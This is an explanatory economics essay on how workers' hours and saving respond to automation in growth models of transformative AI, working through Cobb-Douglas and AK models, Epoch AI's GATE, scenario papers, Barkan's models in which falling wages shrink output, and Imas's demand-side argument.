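# How workers' labour-supply and saving responses to automation change growth models of transformative AI

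## Growth models of automation and the labour supply they assume

A growth model is a set of equations relating an economy's output to its capital (machines, buildings, software), the work its people do and the state of its technology. Economists have begun using these models to study transformative AI, meaning AI that can do most or all economically valuable work and has effects on growth comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution. Their results range from a slightly higher growth rate to output that grows faster every year. For simplicity, most of these models assume that people keep supplying the same amount of work whatever happens to their pay. Labour supply is the amount of work people choose to do at given wages, wealth and expectations, measured in hours or in people working. If automation lowered wages or made some people rich, people would probably change how much they work,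 and they might also change how much they save, which funds new machines.

### Production with people and without them

The usual starting point is the Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = A K^a L^(1−a)

Y is output, K is capital, L is human labour and A is the level of technology. In competitive markets the exponent a, about one third in rich countries, is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. The remaining 1−a, called the labour share, goes to human workers.

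With L fixed, capital runs into diminishing returns because there are more machines but no more people to run them. Doubling K raises output by only 26 per cent, because 2^(1/3) is about 1.26, and the return on one more unit of capital drops to 63 per cent of what it was. Suppose people save a constant share s of output (the saving rate) and a fraction d of the capital stock wears out each year. Capital then grows by sY − dK a year. As K rises, depreciation rises faster than saving until the two are equal, and growth stops unless A improves. Output at that point is proportional to L. Ten per cent less human work would cut output by about 7 per cent at once and by 10 per cent in the end, after the capital stock had shrunk to match, but would not change the long-run growth rate.

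Now let machines do the work of people. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review that puts the main models into one framework, work through a case where capital takes two forms. Owners can use it as equipment for workers, or as robots, each unit of which does the work of θ people. If z is the share they use as equipment, then

Y = A (zK)^a (L + θ(1−z)K)^(1−a)

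While capital is scarce relative to labour, people are the cheaper option, nobody builds robots, and this is just Cobb-Douglas again. Once K/L passes (1/θ) × a/(1−a), robots pay. Owners then divide their capital so that a unit earns the same in either form, and putting that division back into the equation gives

Y = A c (θ^(1−a) K + θ^(−a) L), where c = a^a (1−a)^(1−a)

The exponent on K is now one. Adding machines no longer leads to a shortage of workers, because some of the machines do the workers' jobs. As K grows, the human term becomes negligible and the labour share falls towards zero. This leaves the AK model, Y = AK, in which output is proportional to capital and returns to capital do not diminish. Here A is the yearly output of a unit of capital, which Trammell and Korinek read as the number of machines a machine can build in a year. Capital grows at the rate sA − d. With s = 0.25,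 A = 0.4 and d = 0.05, that is 5 per cent a year, indefinitely, without any technical progress.

### Kinds of growth

Growth is exponential when its percentage rate is constant. At 3 per cent a year, output doubles about every 23 years. An AK economy with fixed A settles into exponential growth.

Growth is superexponential when its percentage rate rises over time. If the rate starts at 3 per cent and rises by a tenth of its value each year, it reaches about 30 per cent after 24 years. An AK economy grows roughly this way when A improves steadily. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second.

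A model has a finite-time singularity when its output becomes infinite at a definite date. If the growth rate is proportional to output and starts at 3 per cent, the first doubling takes 17 years, the next 8 and the next 4, and output becomes infinite after 33 years. Trammell and Korinek call this hyperbolic growth, and find it where automated research feeds back strongly enough on production. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so the equations must stop applying by that date.

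Natural resources are one possible earlier limit on growth. In Trammell and Korinek's framework, if land and minerals earn a constant 5 per cent of income, full automation of production with steadily improving technology gives exponential rather than superexponential growth. The growth rate is 1/0.05 = 20 times the rate of technical progress, compared with 1.5 times when capital's share of income is a third. Growth would still be far faster than any on record.

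### One worker's choice of hours

If a person earns 20 an hour, works 40 hours a week and has no other income, a fall in her wage to 18 affects her hours in two ways. She now gives up less income by taking an hour off, which pulls her towards working less. This is the substitution effect, the change in hours because an hour of work buys more or less, holding well-being constant. But the lower wage also makes her poorer, which pushes her to work more to recover some of the lost income. This is the income effect, the change in hours because someone has become richer or poorer. Theory alone does not determine which effect is larger.

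A standard way to write her problem is that she works until

w c^(−η) = ψ h^(1/φ)

where w is the wage, c consumption, h hours and ψ a constant for how much she dislikes work. The left side is what another hour's pay is worth to her and the right side what another hour of lost leisure costs. A high η means that extra consumption loses its value quickly as she gets richer; a high φ means that she is relaxed about moving her hours around.

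An elasticity of labour supply is the percentage change in hours worked for a 1 per cent change in the wage. There are several, which differ in what they hold constant. The table uses an illustrative value of φ = 0.5 and gives the worker's new weekly hours in brackets.

| Elasticity | What it measures | Formula | With η = 1 | With η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshallian | the whole response to a lasting wage change, with income free to change | (1−η)/(η+1/φ) | 0 (40.0) | −0.25 (41.1) |
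| Hicksian | the substitution effect alone, holding well-being constant | 1/(η+1/φ) | 0.33 (38.6) | 0.25 (39.0) |
| Frisch | the response holding the marginal utility of wealth constant | φ | 0.5 (37.9) | 0.5 (37.9) |

The marginal utility of wealth is the value to a worker of one more unit of lifetime resources. A wage cut that lasts a week hardly changes it, so the Frisch elasticity describes her response, which is to take time off that week and make up the hours later. The Marshallian elasticity describes her response to a permanent cut, and it can be negative.

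Whether a worker takes a job, as opposed to how many hours she works, depends on her reservation wage, the wage below which she supplies no work. Suppose the job is 40 hours a week or nothing, and she takes it only if it raises her consumption by at least half. If she has 400 a week from other sources, she needs 200 from the job, so her reservation wage is 5 an hour. If she has 1,600 a week, it is 20 an hour. If she has no other income, she accepts any wage. Dividends and public transfers therefore raise reservation wages, and full automation would very likely increase at least one of them.

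### The choice between consuming now and later

Capital comes from saving, so a growth model also needs a rule for that. Some modellers simply fix the saving rate. Others derive it from the Euler equation, the condition that a household gains nothing by moving a unit of consumption between today and tomorrow:

growth rate of consumption = (r − δ)/η

Here r is the interest rate, δ is the rate at which the household discounts the future simply because it comes later, and η is the same parameter as in the worker's problem. If r exceeds δ, the household postpones some consumption, so its consumption rises over time. A household with a high η is less willing to postpone consumption because it cares less about being richer later.

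The equation determines how fast consumption grows, and the economy's productive capacity then determines the saving rate. In the AK example the interest rate is A − d, or 35 per cent. With δ at 1 per cent and η = 2, the household wants its consumption to grow by 17 per cent a year, which requires a saving rate of 55 per cent. With η = 5, it chooses growth of about 7 per cent and a saving rate of about 30 per cent. Plausible preferences thus allow a wide range of growth rates even when the technology is known exactly.

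Trammell and Korinek argue that, for any constant η, low saving could not prevent superexponential growth. If A improves steadily, the interest rate rises with it, and the value of an invested unit grows faster than any exponential. Under the Euler equation, consumption follows the same kind of path, and dividing by η slows its growth but leaves it superexponential. The result could fail if η rose without bound, and quickly enough, as people got richer. The argument assumes an investor who follows the Euler equation. They also note that people who live mainly on wages currently save less than people who live mainly on capital income, so a shift of income between the groups would separately affect the saving rate.

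### Fixed labour and falling wages in Trammell and Korinek's framework

Trammell and Korinek hold human labour constant, at L̄, throughout their discussion of automated production. This assumption leaves out an important response, since wages change in their results and workers could react by working more or less.

If machines and people are perfect substitutes, so that Y = AK + BL, the wage is B and does not change as capital accumulates. If they are good but imperfect substitutes, a growing capital stock still complements people a little, and wages rise rapidly with output.

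Wages can also fall while output rises. Suppose one sector uses only robots and another uses people and equipment. As robots improve, owners take equipment out of the human sector to invest in robots, leaving workers with less. Wages then grow at the rate of progress in the human sector minus a/(1−a) times the rate of progress in robots. With a = 1/3, human-sector progress of 2 per cent a year and robot progress of 10 per cent, wages fall by 3 per cent a year. If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, a natural resource earns a constant share of income, and technical progress improves only the machines, the wage tends to zero, yet people in the model keep working the same hours.

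### GATE: a planner who never asks about leisure

*GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, is a much more detailed simulation by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. It has three modules. The first turns investment in chips and research into computing power, adjusted for better algorithms. The second turns computing power into automation. Using more of it for training widens the range of tasks that AI can do, and using more to run the trained systems supplies more "digital workers" per task. The third combines human and digital workers, ordinary capital and an optional fixed factor such as land into world output, part of which is reinvested in AI.

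The production function is Cobb-Douglas, with a composite of labour tasks in place of L. According to Epoch AI's documentation, expanding any single input brings diminishing returns, so growth accelerates when capital and effective labour expand together. Automation gradually turns labour into an input that investment can expand, and the economy converges on AK-style dynamics. The economist Ben Golub, in a review on Epoch AI's website, disputes this wording. In his view, algorithms and specialised capital accumulate, and a digital worker is just those things in operation. The growth mechanism is the same under either description.

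In GATE, a single imaginary planner chooses how much to save, splitting output between consumption and several kinds of investment to maximise the discounted utility of a representative household. That utility depends only on consumption. Since leisure has no value, the planner puts every available person to work at every date. Hours are therefore fixed, and the human workforce grows at a constant rate whatever AI does. The paper lists consumption-leisure trade-offs and income effects among its omissions. The current version also does not compute wages, so the model cannot show how workers would respond to changes in pay.

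By default, workers move without friction from automated tasks to the remaining ones. The alternative setting ties each worker permanently to one task. The paper describes these workers as leaving the labour force once AI takes over their task, but its equations keep them working alongside the digital workers.

The difference between the two settings is large because tasks are complements, so a shortage in one holds back the whole. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, and digital workers are so plentiful that automated tasks hold nothing back. With half of all tasks automated, the labour composite reaches four times its original level if everyone moves to the remaining tasks, and only twice if nobody can. With 90 per cent automated, the multiples are 100 and 10. Production still needs these remaining human-only tasks, which machines cannot yet do or which law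 or custom reserves for people. In this limiting case, the composite is proportional to the human work that goes into them. If people cut their hours on those tasks by a tenth, the composite would shrink by a tenth, however many digital workers there were. This would stay true until the last task was automated. Labour supply could therefore matter a good deal in GATE, but the model leaves out the labour supply decision.

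Golub notes in his review that, given sufficiently complete markets, a market would produce the planner's solution, apart from research spillovers that investors do not capture. (An add-on lets users scale research down for that reason.) That condition is demanding, because it would presumably require insurance for young workers against their skills becoming worthless, which nobody sells. A planner model with one household also cannot represent the difference between people who own the machines and people who compete with them.

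### The September 2026 scenarios: losing a job without leaving the labour force

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, covers a shorter horizon, up to 2030, and models the labour market in more detail. It divides workers into those in cognitive occupations, which make up 62 per cent of US employment and which AI affects directly, and those in all other occupations, which it does not. AI takes over tasks in the cognitive occupations, so firms want fewer workers there. Pay closes only half of its gap to the market-clearing level each year, so firms lay workers off in the meantime. When these workers look for jobs outside their own group, their search is only 17 per cent as effective as within it in the mildest scenario, and 4 per cent in the most extreme.

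| Outcome in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, relative to no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, relative to no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage, relative to no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

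Employment falls steeply in the extreme scenario because cognitive pay adjusts slowly and firms lay workers off, not because anyone decides to work less. The labour force grows by 0.33 per cent a year with or without AI, and everybody in it is either employed or searching. If cognitive pay adjusted at once, firms would have no reason for these layoffs, and everyone attached to the cognitive group would accept the lower wage, since workers in the model have no reservation wage. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that much occupational change has historically happened through people entering and leaving the labour force, but say that they concentrate on workers who have to pass through unemployment.

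They do not model saving decisions explicitly either. They assume a fixed supply schedule for capital, on which a 1 per cent higher rental price increases the quantity supplied by 3 per cent. In the substantial scenario, before accounting for unemployment, this puts the wage 1.9 per cent above its no-AI path, compared with 5.5 per cent if capital were in unlimited supply at the old price. If the supply of capital were unresponsive enough, the wage would fall below that path. Whether workers gain from automation therefore depends partly on how much capital savers are willing to supply.

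The assumption of fixed labour supply is easier to defend here than in the long-run models, because the average wage rises in all three scenarios and five years is a short time for work habits to change. I am more doubtful about it in the extreme scenario, where capital income ends up 81 per cent higher than without AI while cognitive workers face lower pay and a long job search.

### Why modellers fix labour supply

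Part of the reason is tractability. With perfect reallocation, the planner in GATE needs to track only one number for human labour. The *GATE* paper explains that even partial reallocation would tie the allocation of labour to the investment plan, since it would matter how soon each task was due for automation. Letting workers choose their hours would add another decision at every date.

The other reason is that a constant has been a decent approximation. Hours per adult in the United States have changed little since the Second World War while real wages have multiplied, though over longer periods, and in many other rich countries, hours have drifted down. The worker's condition shows why they might hold steady. With η = 1 it becomes

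h = (w/(ψc))^φ

so hours depend only on the ratio of the wage to consumption. Growth in the industrial era has kept that ratio roughly stable, because the labour share has been roughly constant and wages have risen along with everything else.

Automation would break this link. Suppose a household owns a share of the capital stock in an AK economy, and its consumption grows by 5 per cent a year while its wage stays flat. With φ = 0.5, its hours fall by 2.5 per cent a year, so a 40-hour week becomes a 20-hour week in about 28 years. If the wage fell as well, hours would decline faster. A household that owns no capital can consume only what it earns. With η = 1, it keeps working 40 hours however low the wage goes, and with η = 2, it works longer as the wage falls. The same fall in wages could therefore sharply reduce hours in some workplaces and lengthen them in others, depending on whether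 the workers own capital.

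## Working less as wages fall, and when output falls too

If wages fall, some people may decide that work is no longer worth their time. If enough of them stop working, an economy could produce less after its machines improve than it did before. Casey Barkan has built two small models in which this happens. In both, owners move capital away from workers and into automation, pay drops, and people work fewer hours. The lost hours were worth more than the machines' extra output.

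### From the profit motive to labour supply

Barkan, in *AI could cause a drop in GDP, even if markets are competitive and efficient*, credits the idea to Artūrs Kaņepājs, who argued in a 2023 forum post that owners can profit from automation that shrinks the economy. If workers receive a share s of output Y0, owners keep the rest. After full automation the owners keep the whole of the new output Y1, so they gain whenever

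Y1 > (1−s) Y0

With a labour share of 60 per cent, owners can gain from automation even if output falls by more than half. Kaņepājs imagined a taxi firm whose drivers are also its passengers. The owners automate if it gets them a few more rides, even though the drivers lose their income and therefore all their rides. His remedy was to pay former employees their previous share of the new output, so that owners would gain only if total output rose.

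The argument doesn't explain why displaced workers couldn't find other jobs by accepting lower pay. A firm could hire them at a profit as long as they produced more than they cost. Kaņepājs simply assumed that no other jobs existed.

*Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (Barkan, 2024) models an economy in which workers have a reservation wage. A single firm, both monopolist and monopsonist, sells all the goods and employs all the workers. It can use capital with workers or in automated production without them. Nothing changes until a unit of capital produces more in automated production than it adds when used with workers. Beyond that point the firm sheds workers, and employment reaches zero by the time automation is about a fifth more productive. Output falls by roughly 40 per cent, compared with 30 per cent in the United States during the Great Depression. Profit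 still rises, because the firm saves more in wages than it loses in output.

Barkan thought at the time that the result needed a lack of competition. His later model shows that it does not.

### The competitive model

Many firms now compete, and all have access to the same two technologies. The old one combines capital and labour in the Cobb-Douglas way, with productivity B. Automation uses capital alone, and each unit produces A. The total capital stock K is fixed. If firms use N units of capital with workers and the rest in automation,

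Y = B N^a L^(1−a) + A (K − N)

Labour supply depends only on the wage W:

L = Lmax (1 − Wr/W)

Here Wr is the reservation wage. As the wage rises without limit, hours approach Lmax. Barkan suggests that a reservation wage might exist because pay could be too low to live on, people could prefer to live on savings or welfare, or a legal minimum wage could rule out lower-paid jobs.

While A is low, all capital works with people, so N = K. Wages and hours settle where the old technology's demand for labour meets supply, and small improvements in automation have no effect on anything. This regime ends when A reaches the return that capital already earns,

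R0 = a B (L0/K)^(1−a)

where L0 is the initial amount of work.

Above R0, owners split their capital so that it earns A in both uses. This fixes the amount of capital per worker in the old technology, and with it the wage:

W = (1−a) B (aB/A)^(a/(1−a))

A higher A means a lower wage, because workers have less capital to work with. Adding up wages and capital income gives

Y = W L + A K = Lmax (W − Wr) + A K

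As A rises, the wage term shrinks and the capital term grows. Output can therefore go either way.

The last regime begins when the wage falls to Wr. Nobody works, all capital is automated, and output is AK, which rises in proportion to A.

### The published example

Barkan illustrates the model with a = 1/2 and with B, K, Wr and Lmax all equal to 1. Before automation, labour demand gives W = 1/(2√L) and labour supply gives W = 1/(1−L). They meet at √L = √2 − 1, so hours are 0.172, the wage is 1.207 and output is 0.414. Capital earns 0.207, and automation becomes profitable when its productivity, A, reaches the same value. As A rises from there, the wage is 1/(4A), hours are 1 − 4A and output is 1/(4A) − 1 + A.

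| Automation productivity A | Wage firms can offer | Hours | Capital in automation | Output | Output with hours fixed at 0.172 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.207 | 1.207 | 0.172 | 0% | 0.414 | 0.414 |
| 0.22 | 1.136 | 0.120 | 38% | 0.356 | 0.415 |
| 0.25 | 1.000 | 0 | 100% | 0.250 | 0.422 |
| 0.30 | 0.833 | 0 | 100% | 0.300 | 0.443 |
| 0.414 | 0.604 | 0 | 100% | 0.414 | 0.518 |

A 21 per cent improvement in automation, from 0.207 to 0.25, takes the economy from its original state to one without workers, and output falls by 40 per cent. Automation must then improve by another two thirds, to 0.414, before output returns to its original level.

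The last column isolates the labour response. If people kept working 0.172 hours whatever the wage, output would never fall. A small rise in A would raise output by that rise multiplied by K − N, the capital already in automation, which cannot be negative. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) derives a general form of this result, in which a 1 per cent rise in automation productivity raises GDP by a percentage equal to the AI sector's share of output. The whole decline in Barkan's example therefore comes from people working less.

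### How large a response the decline needs

When hours respond, a second term appears. Competitive firms make no profit, so when capital's return rises in the old technology, the money comes out of wages. Each unit rise in A lowers the wage by N/L. If ε is the elasticity of labour supply, the lost hours would have produced εN, and so

change in output per unit rise in A = (K − N) − εN

When automation first becomes profitable, N equals K and the first term is zero, so any positive elasticity makes output fall. Output keeps falling until the capital in automation exceeds ε times the capital people still work with.

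How far output falls depends heavily on the labour-supply elasticity, ε. In the published example ε starts at 4.8, so a 1 per cent wage cut reduces hours by almost 5 per cent. The parameters of the 2024 model imply an elasticity of about 11.5. Estimates in labour economics are far smaller. If ε is constant and capital's share is still one half, output falls by at most 0.6 per cent with an elasticity of 0.25, by 2.0 per cent with 0.5 and by 5.5 per cent with 1. The direction of Barkan's result is therefore fairly robust within his model, but the 40 per cent fall comes from an extreme choice of parameters.

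Barkan chose them for simplicity and also offers a milder case. He reckons that a 40-hour week is about half of what people could work, so he sets initial hours at half of Lmax. The initial wage is then twice the reservation wage. Let x be A divided by R0, the level at which automation first pays. The wage is 2Wr/x, hours are Lmax(1 − x/2), and output relative to its starting level is

1/x − 1/2 + x/2

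Output is lowest at x = √2, where it is 0.914 times its initial level. This is a drop of about 8.6 per cent, though Barkan gives 8 per cent. Either figure is around twice the fall in US GDP in the 2008 recession. At that point the wage has fallen by 29 per cent and hours by 41 per cent. Output falls by more than the 5.5 per cent implied by a constant elasticity of 1 because the elasticity starts at 1 but rises to 2.4 as the wage falls towards Wr.

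Output starts to rise again while people are still working, unlike in the published example. It returns to its original level at x = 2, just as the last people stop working. With this supply curve and a = 1/2, output starts to rise before human work ends whenever initial hours exceed 38 per cent of Lmax.

### Fixed capital, workers without capital, and falling wages

In a comment on Barkan's post, Caleb Maresca, who has modelled how households would behave if they expected transformative AI, attributed the result to the assumptions that labour supply responds only to the wage and that the capital stock is constant. He thought the result was most relevant to a very fast takeoff, in which AI improves before much new capital can accumulate.

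At the lowest point of output in the milder case, 12 per cent more capital would cancel the fall, because the extra capital would go into automation and leave the wage unchanged. An economy whose capital grew by 3 per cent a year would accumulate that much in about four years. Owners would also have a strong reason to invest faster, since the return on capital would have risen by 41 per cent by then. Capital accumulation therefore limits how long the decline can last, apart from its effect on long-run growth.

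The assumption that workers own no capital has the opposite effect. If they owned some, automation would raise their capital income as it lowered their wages, and both changes would encourage them to work less. If the workers in the published example owned all of the capital, they would work slightly less to begin with and stop working entirely at A = 0.225 instead of 0.25. Output would fall from 0.387 to 0.225, or by 42 per cent.

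In the model, labour supply also depends only on today's wage, but people who expect their jobs to disappear might work more beforehand to build up savings. Maresca raised this possibility too, and Barkan agreed it could matter.

Neither of them examined the premise of falling wages closely enough. In Barkan's model, automated capital is a perfect substitute for production by workers, and B stays constant. With a = 1/2, the wage would hold steady if B improved half as fast as A. In the milder case, a 19 per cent improvement in B would offset the effect on the wage of the whole 41 per cent rise in A that brings output to its lowest point. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), output per worker rises whether or not AI complements labour, but the wage rises only if it does. Autor and Kausik (2026) are more optimistic. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, they estimate that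 the labour share in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries is above the level that would maximise wages, so further automation should raise pay even as workers' share of income declines. If wages rose, people would work more under Barkan's own supply curve and add to output.

Wages could also rise first and fall later. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) increase the share of automated tasks while holding labour and capital fixed. The total wage bill rises to a peak and then declines, although output keeps growing. If that pattern is right, Barkan's mechanism would become relevant only late in automation.

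### Lower output, more leisure

A fall in GDP need not mean that something has gone wrong here, because GDP counts what people produce for the market and leaves out the value of their time. When people give up low-paid work for leisure, the economy looks poorer than it is. In Barkan's later model, with competitive markets and no legal minimum wage, workers give up only those hours that are worth more to them than the pay on offer.

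In the case where workers own all the capital, output falls by 42 per cent, yet everybody is better off. They could have kept using the old technology, but they chose to stop working and let the machines produce less, because they valued the free time more than the lost goods.

When workers own nothing, there are winners and losers. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models firms choosing between employing people with AI and replacing them, and it offers a way to measure the workers' loss. Each worker has a participation cost, the value of what she would do if she did not work. Subtracting these costs from the wage bill gives the workers' gain from having jobs. In the published example, this divides the original wage bill of 0.207 into 0.188 of participation costs and 0.019 of gain. Workers lose the 0.019. Capital income rises by 0.043, so owners could compensate them fully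 and keep more than half of the increase, though nothing in the model makes them do so.

This loss may be unrealistically small, and the reason is the labour supply curve. Barkan shows that it follows from a household with utility

(2 Lmax Wr + C)(2 Lmax − L)

where C is what the household buys with its wages. It behaves as if it already had 2 Lmax Wr units of consumption from somewhere else. In the published example that is 2 units, almost five times the output of the entire economy. No public transfer could provide it. If it stands for something real, such as food grown at home, workers can stop earning at little cost. If they have no such resource, losing their wages would be a disaster, and they would have every reason to keep working at pay below Wr. The assumption that makes people leave work so readily is also what makes leaving so cheap.

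The source of the reservation wage also matters, because the same supply curve can describe people who stop working for different reasons. A person who prefers to live on savings has made a choice whose value GDP does not include. Someone kept out of work by a legal minimum wage would have accepted less, so the economy loses her output and she gains nothing she wanted. Where the wage no longer buys enough food, people stop working because they cannot survive on the pay, and the lost hours are not leisure.

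Measured output still matters for the public finances because governments can tax wages and profits but not free time. Barkan worries that even a temporary fall in GDP could reduce tax revenue enough to destabilise governments and undermine a universal basic income. In his example, a government that taxed only wages would lose all its revenue, while one that taxed only capital income would collect 21 per cent more.

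### When poorer workers work more

Everything so far assumes that the substitution effect is stronger than the income effect. For someone who lives on wages, the reverse is quite plausible. Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos (2017), in *How do Hours Worked Vary with Income?*, found that adults in low-income countries work substantially more hours than those in high-income countries, which is consistent with a strong income effect.

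If ε is negative, people work longer as their pay falls, so automation increases output faster than it would with fixed hours. The labour term in the output equation changes sign. For example, if workers have no other income, η = 2 and φ = 0.5 give an elasticity of −0.25, and output rises by (K − N) + 0.25N for each unit rise in A.

Barkan's 2024 paper includes a version of this in which households need a minimum amount of consumption to survive. They work more as the wage falls, until it can no longer buy that minimum, and then they stop working. He reports nearly the same predictions for output and employment as in his main case. This result is for a single employer, which can get more hours by paying less and so has reason to keep pay at subsistence from the start. Automation then causes only the drop in labour supply to zero.

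The path is very different with competing firms. Suppose survival requires 1 unit of consumption, people can work at most 1 unit of time, and they supply L = 1/2 + 1/(2W). Keep a = 1/2 and K = 1, and choose B so that the initial wage is 2. Hours then start at 0.75 and output at 3. As A doubles, the wage halves to 1, hours rise to their maximum, and output rises to 4, compared with 3.75 if hours were fixed. Any further increase in A pushes the wage below subsistence, so workers who have no other support can no longer live on their pay, and output drops back to 3.

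GDP is again a poor guide, this time in the opposite direction, because it grows by a third while workers become poorer and give up all their spare time.

In a real economy, some people can afford to stop working when pay falls and others have to work longer, so total hours could rise or fall.

### Transfers and the reservation wage

A basic income would move some people from the second group to the first. In the milder case, a grant to workers worth a tenth of output, paid for by capital owners, raises the reservation wage by 10 per cent. Before any automation, the grant reduces hours by about 6 per cent and output by about 3 per cent. Taxes on earnings also raise the wage firms must offer. A person who wants to take home 15 an hour needs a wage of 20 if the tax rate is 25 per cent.

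Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Burning the Bridge*, includes this tax effect in a model of a small open economy whose firms replace local workers with AI agents bought from abroad. He leaves out the effect of grants by keeping the reservation wage fixed when grants change. While wages are above the reservation level, everyone has work and cost-saving use of agents raises the volume of domestic production. Once wages fall to that level, displaced hours go unused, and wider use of agents in local services always lowers domestic income if the foreign suppliers' costs stay the same.

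Part of that loss comes from payments to foreign suppliers, which Barkan's closed economy does not have, so its size depends on how much of the cost saving those suppliers capture. Using Brazilian data as a reference, Levy Yeyati calculates that further use of agents in local services reduces value added at constant prices if the suppliers' bargaining share is above about 0.15, however cheap the agents are to run. The threshold for exporters is about 0.66, because they can pay for the agents by selling more abroad.

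### Too few buyers

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas considers a different route to falling output. In the economy he describes, displaced workers have no income to spend, so firms leave machines idle for lack of customers. In Barkan's model, by contrast, firms sell everything they produce and workers turn down the wage on offer.

He starts with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and no more. When machines take over fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves and total output rises. When machines take over the groves as well, the workers earn nothing. The island then produces only the 200 units a day that the owners want, although its machines could make 10,000.

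In the formal version, spending determines output:

Y = k/(1 − m)

Here k is baseline consumption, which rises as prices fall but only up to a limit, and m is the average share of additional income that people spend. If workers spend 90 per cent of an extra unit of income and owners spend 20 per cent, then m is 0.62 when the labour share is 60 per cent, and with k = 38 output is 100. If AI then cuts the labour share to 5 per cent and prices by 30 per cent, k rises only to 40 because people are close to having all they want. Since m drops to 0.235, output falls to about 52.

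Those numbers depend on people wanting little more when goods become cheaper. If k doubled, output would hardly fall, and if k rose by a factor of more than 2.1, output would grow even with a labour share of zero.

The simple model also ignores what happens to owners' savings, which would normally finance investment, another form of spending. Imas adds investment to the model and finds that it would have to rise from 15 per cent of output to more than half to keep output at 100. If interest rates cannot fall far enough to raise investment that much, output settles at about 37.

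Imas thinks negative growth is unlikely. He expects automation to be gradual and people to keep an advantage in work that needs physical presence or trust, so the labour share would fall by much less. He also doubts that the rich will run out of things to buy, since earlier generations did not anticipate air conditioning or video games. New products would also give savers something to invest in. Governments would probably respond before GDP shrank. But he expects weak demand to make growth slower than most forecasts of AI-driven growth assume. That seems a fair reading of his model, because its large numbers come from combining nearly complete automation with owners whose wants are nearly satisfied.

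Later models produce a demand problem without satiation. In Banerjee and Wang's model, the owners and the AI supplier spend their extra income outside the local market. Automation lowers wages, which makes hiring cheaper but also leaves local people with less to spend. If the lost spending outweighs the cheaper hiring, the same town can end up with either high employment or widespread automation, depending on what firms expect each other to do. They find that high employment is better even after subtracting the participation costs of work, so their automated economy is inefficient, unlike Barkan's competitive one. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), firms also automate more than is efficient, and more productive AI widens the gap, because total sales depend on workers' incomes and not on how much the machines can make.

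The effect of policies such as transfers to workers depends on whether output falls because of labour supply or because of demand. In Imas's model of an automated economy, transferring a tenth of total income from owners to workers would raise spending and increase output by about 10 per cent. In Barkan's model, a similar transfer raises the reservation wage and reduces output, although the workers who receive it are better off.

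## Working more or less in anticipation of automation

The workers in Barkan's models do nothing to prepare for lower pay, even when it is certain. Maresca objected in his comment on *AI could cause a drop in GDP even if markets are competitive* that people who saw machines taking over their jobs would want to work more, to build up savings before their labour became worthless and only capital brought in an income.

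Barkan accepted this and added that the need to subsist could have the same effect. But he argued that the amount of work will still drop once wages are too low to live on. The two claims are compatible because Maresca was describing the years before wages collapse and Barkan the years after.

Maresca thought a proper treatment would need households that plan ahead and a capital stock that grows with their saving. This is difficult with Barkan's technology. If automation improves steadily and people can save, growth becomes superexponential and the economy never settles. Maresca's method, which he used to study saving in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), needs a settled economy at both ends of the transition. A single worker's plan is much easier to solve, and it is enough to find out when she would work more.

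### When to work

Suppose a worker knows her future wages, chooses her own hours, and can save or borrow at the interest rate r. In each year t she works until

w(t) m(t) = ψ h(t)^(1/φ)

This is the earlier condition for one worker's hours, with m standing for c^(−η), the value to her of one more unit of consumption. Dividing next year's condition by this year's gives

[h(t+1)/h(t)]^(1/φ) = [w(t+1)/w(t)] × [m(t+1)/m(t)]

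The Euler equation supplies the last ratio. If b, her discount factor, is the weight she gives next year's well-being relative to this year's, the equation becomes m(t) = b(1+r) m(t+1). Substituting that and raising both sides to the power φ gives the timing rule:

h(t+1)/h(t) = [(w(t+1)/w(t)) / (b(1+r))]^φ

Consumption has dropped out, and the exponent is the Frisch elasticity.

If a worker expects her wage to fall by 20 per cent, with r = 10 per cent, b = 0.97 and φ = 0.5, her hours next year will be about 13 per cent below this year's. The lower wage alone would reduce them by 11 per cent. The rest comes from interest, because pay earned this year has an extra year to grow. At the 35 per cent interest rate in the earlier AK example, hours would fall by about 13 per cent a year even if the wage stayed constant.

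The rule determines the ratio between her hours at different times, but not their level. A 40-hour week followed by one of 34.6 hours satisfies it, as do 46.2 followed by 40 and 30 followed by 26. Maresca's claim is about the level, which depends on the worker's expected lifetime wealth, meaning her savings plus everything she expects to earn and receive. If she learns that she will be poorer, m rises in every year, and she works more in every year when she can still earn something.

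### How much to work

Two periods are enough to work out the level. Let η = 1, so that utility is logarithmic in consumption, and φ = 0.5, with no interest and no discounting. Without automation the worker earns the same wage in both periods and works 40 hours a week. Call her earnings in one such period w. With automation, her wage is unchanged now and zero later, but she may receive an income of T times w in the second period from dividends or the government. She spreads her total income evenly over the two periods. If h is her hours now as a multiple of 40, her condition becomes

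h² (h + T) = 2

| Income in the second period | Weekly hours now | Change from no automation | Consumption per period | Saving now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50.4 | +26% | 0.63w | 0.63w |
| 0.5w | 44.5 | +11% | 0.81w | 0.31w |
| w | 40.0 | none | w | none |
| 3w | 29.3 | −27% | 1.87w | borrows 1.13w |
| 3w, but she cannot borrow | 40.0 | none | w now, 3w later | none |

The worker in the first row behaves as Maresca expected. She works a quarter more than she otherwise would and still consumes 37 per cent less, because one period's earnings have to last for two. With η = 2 she would work 41 per cent more.

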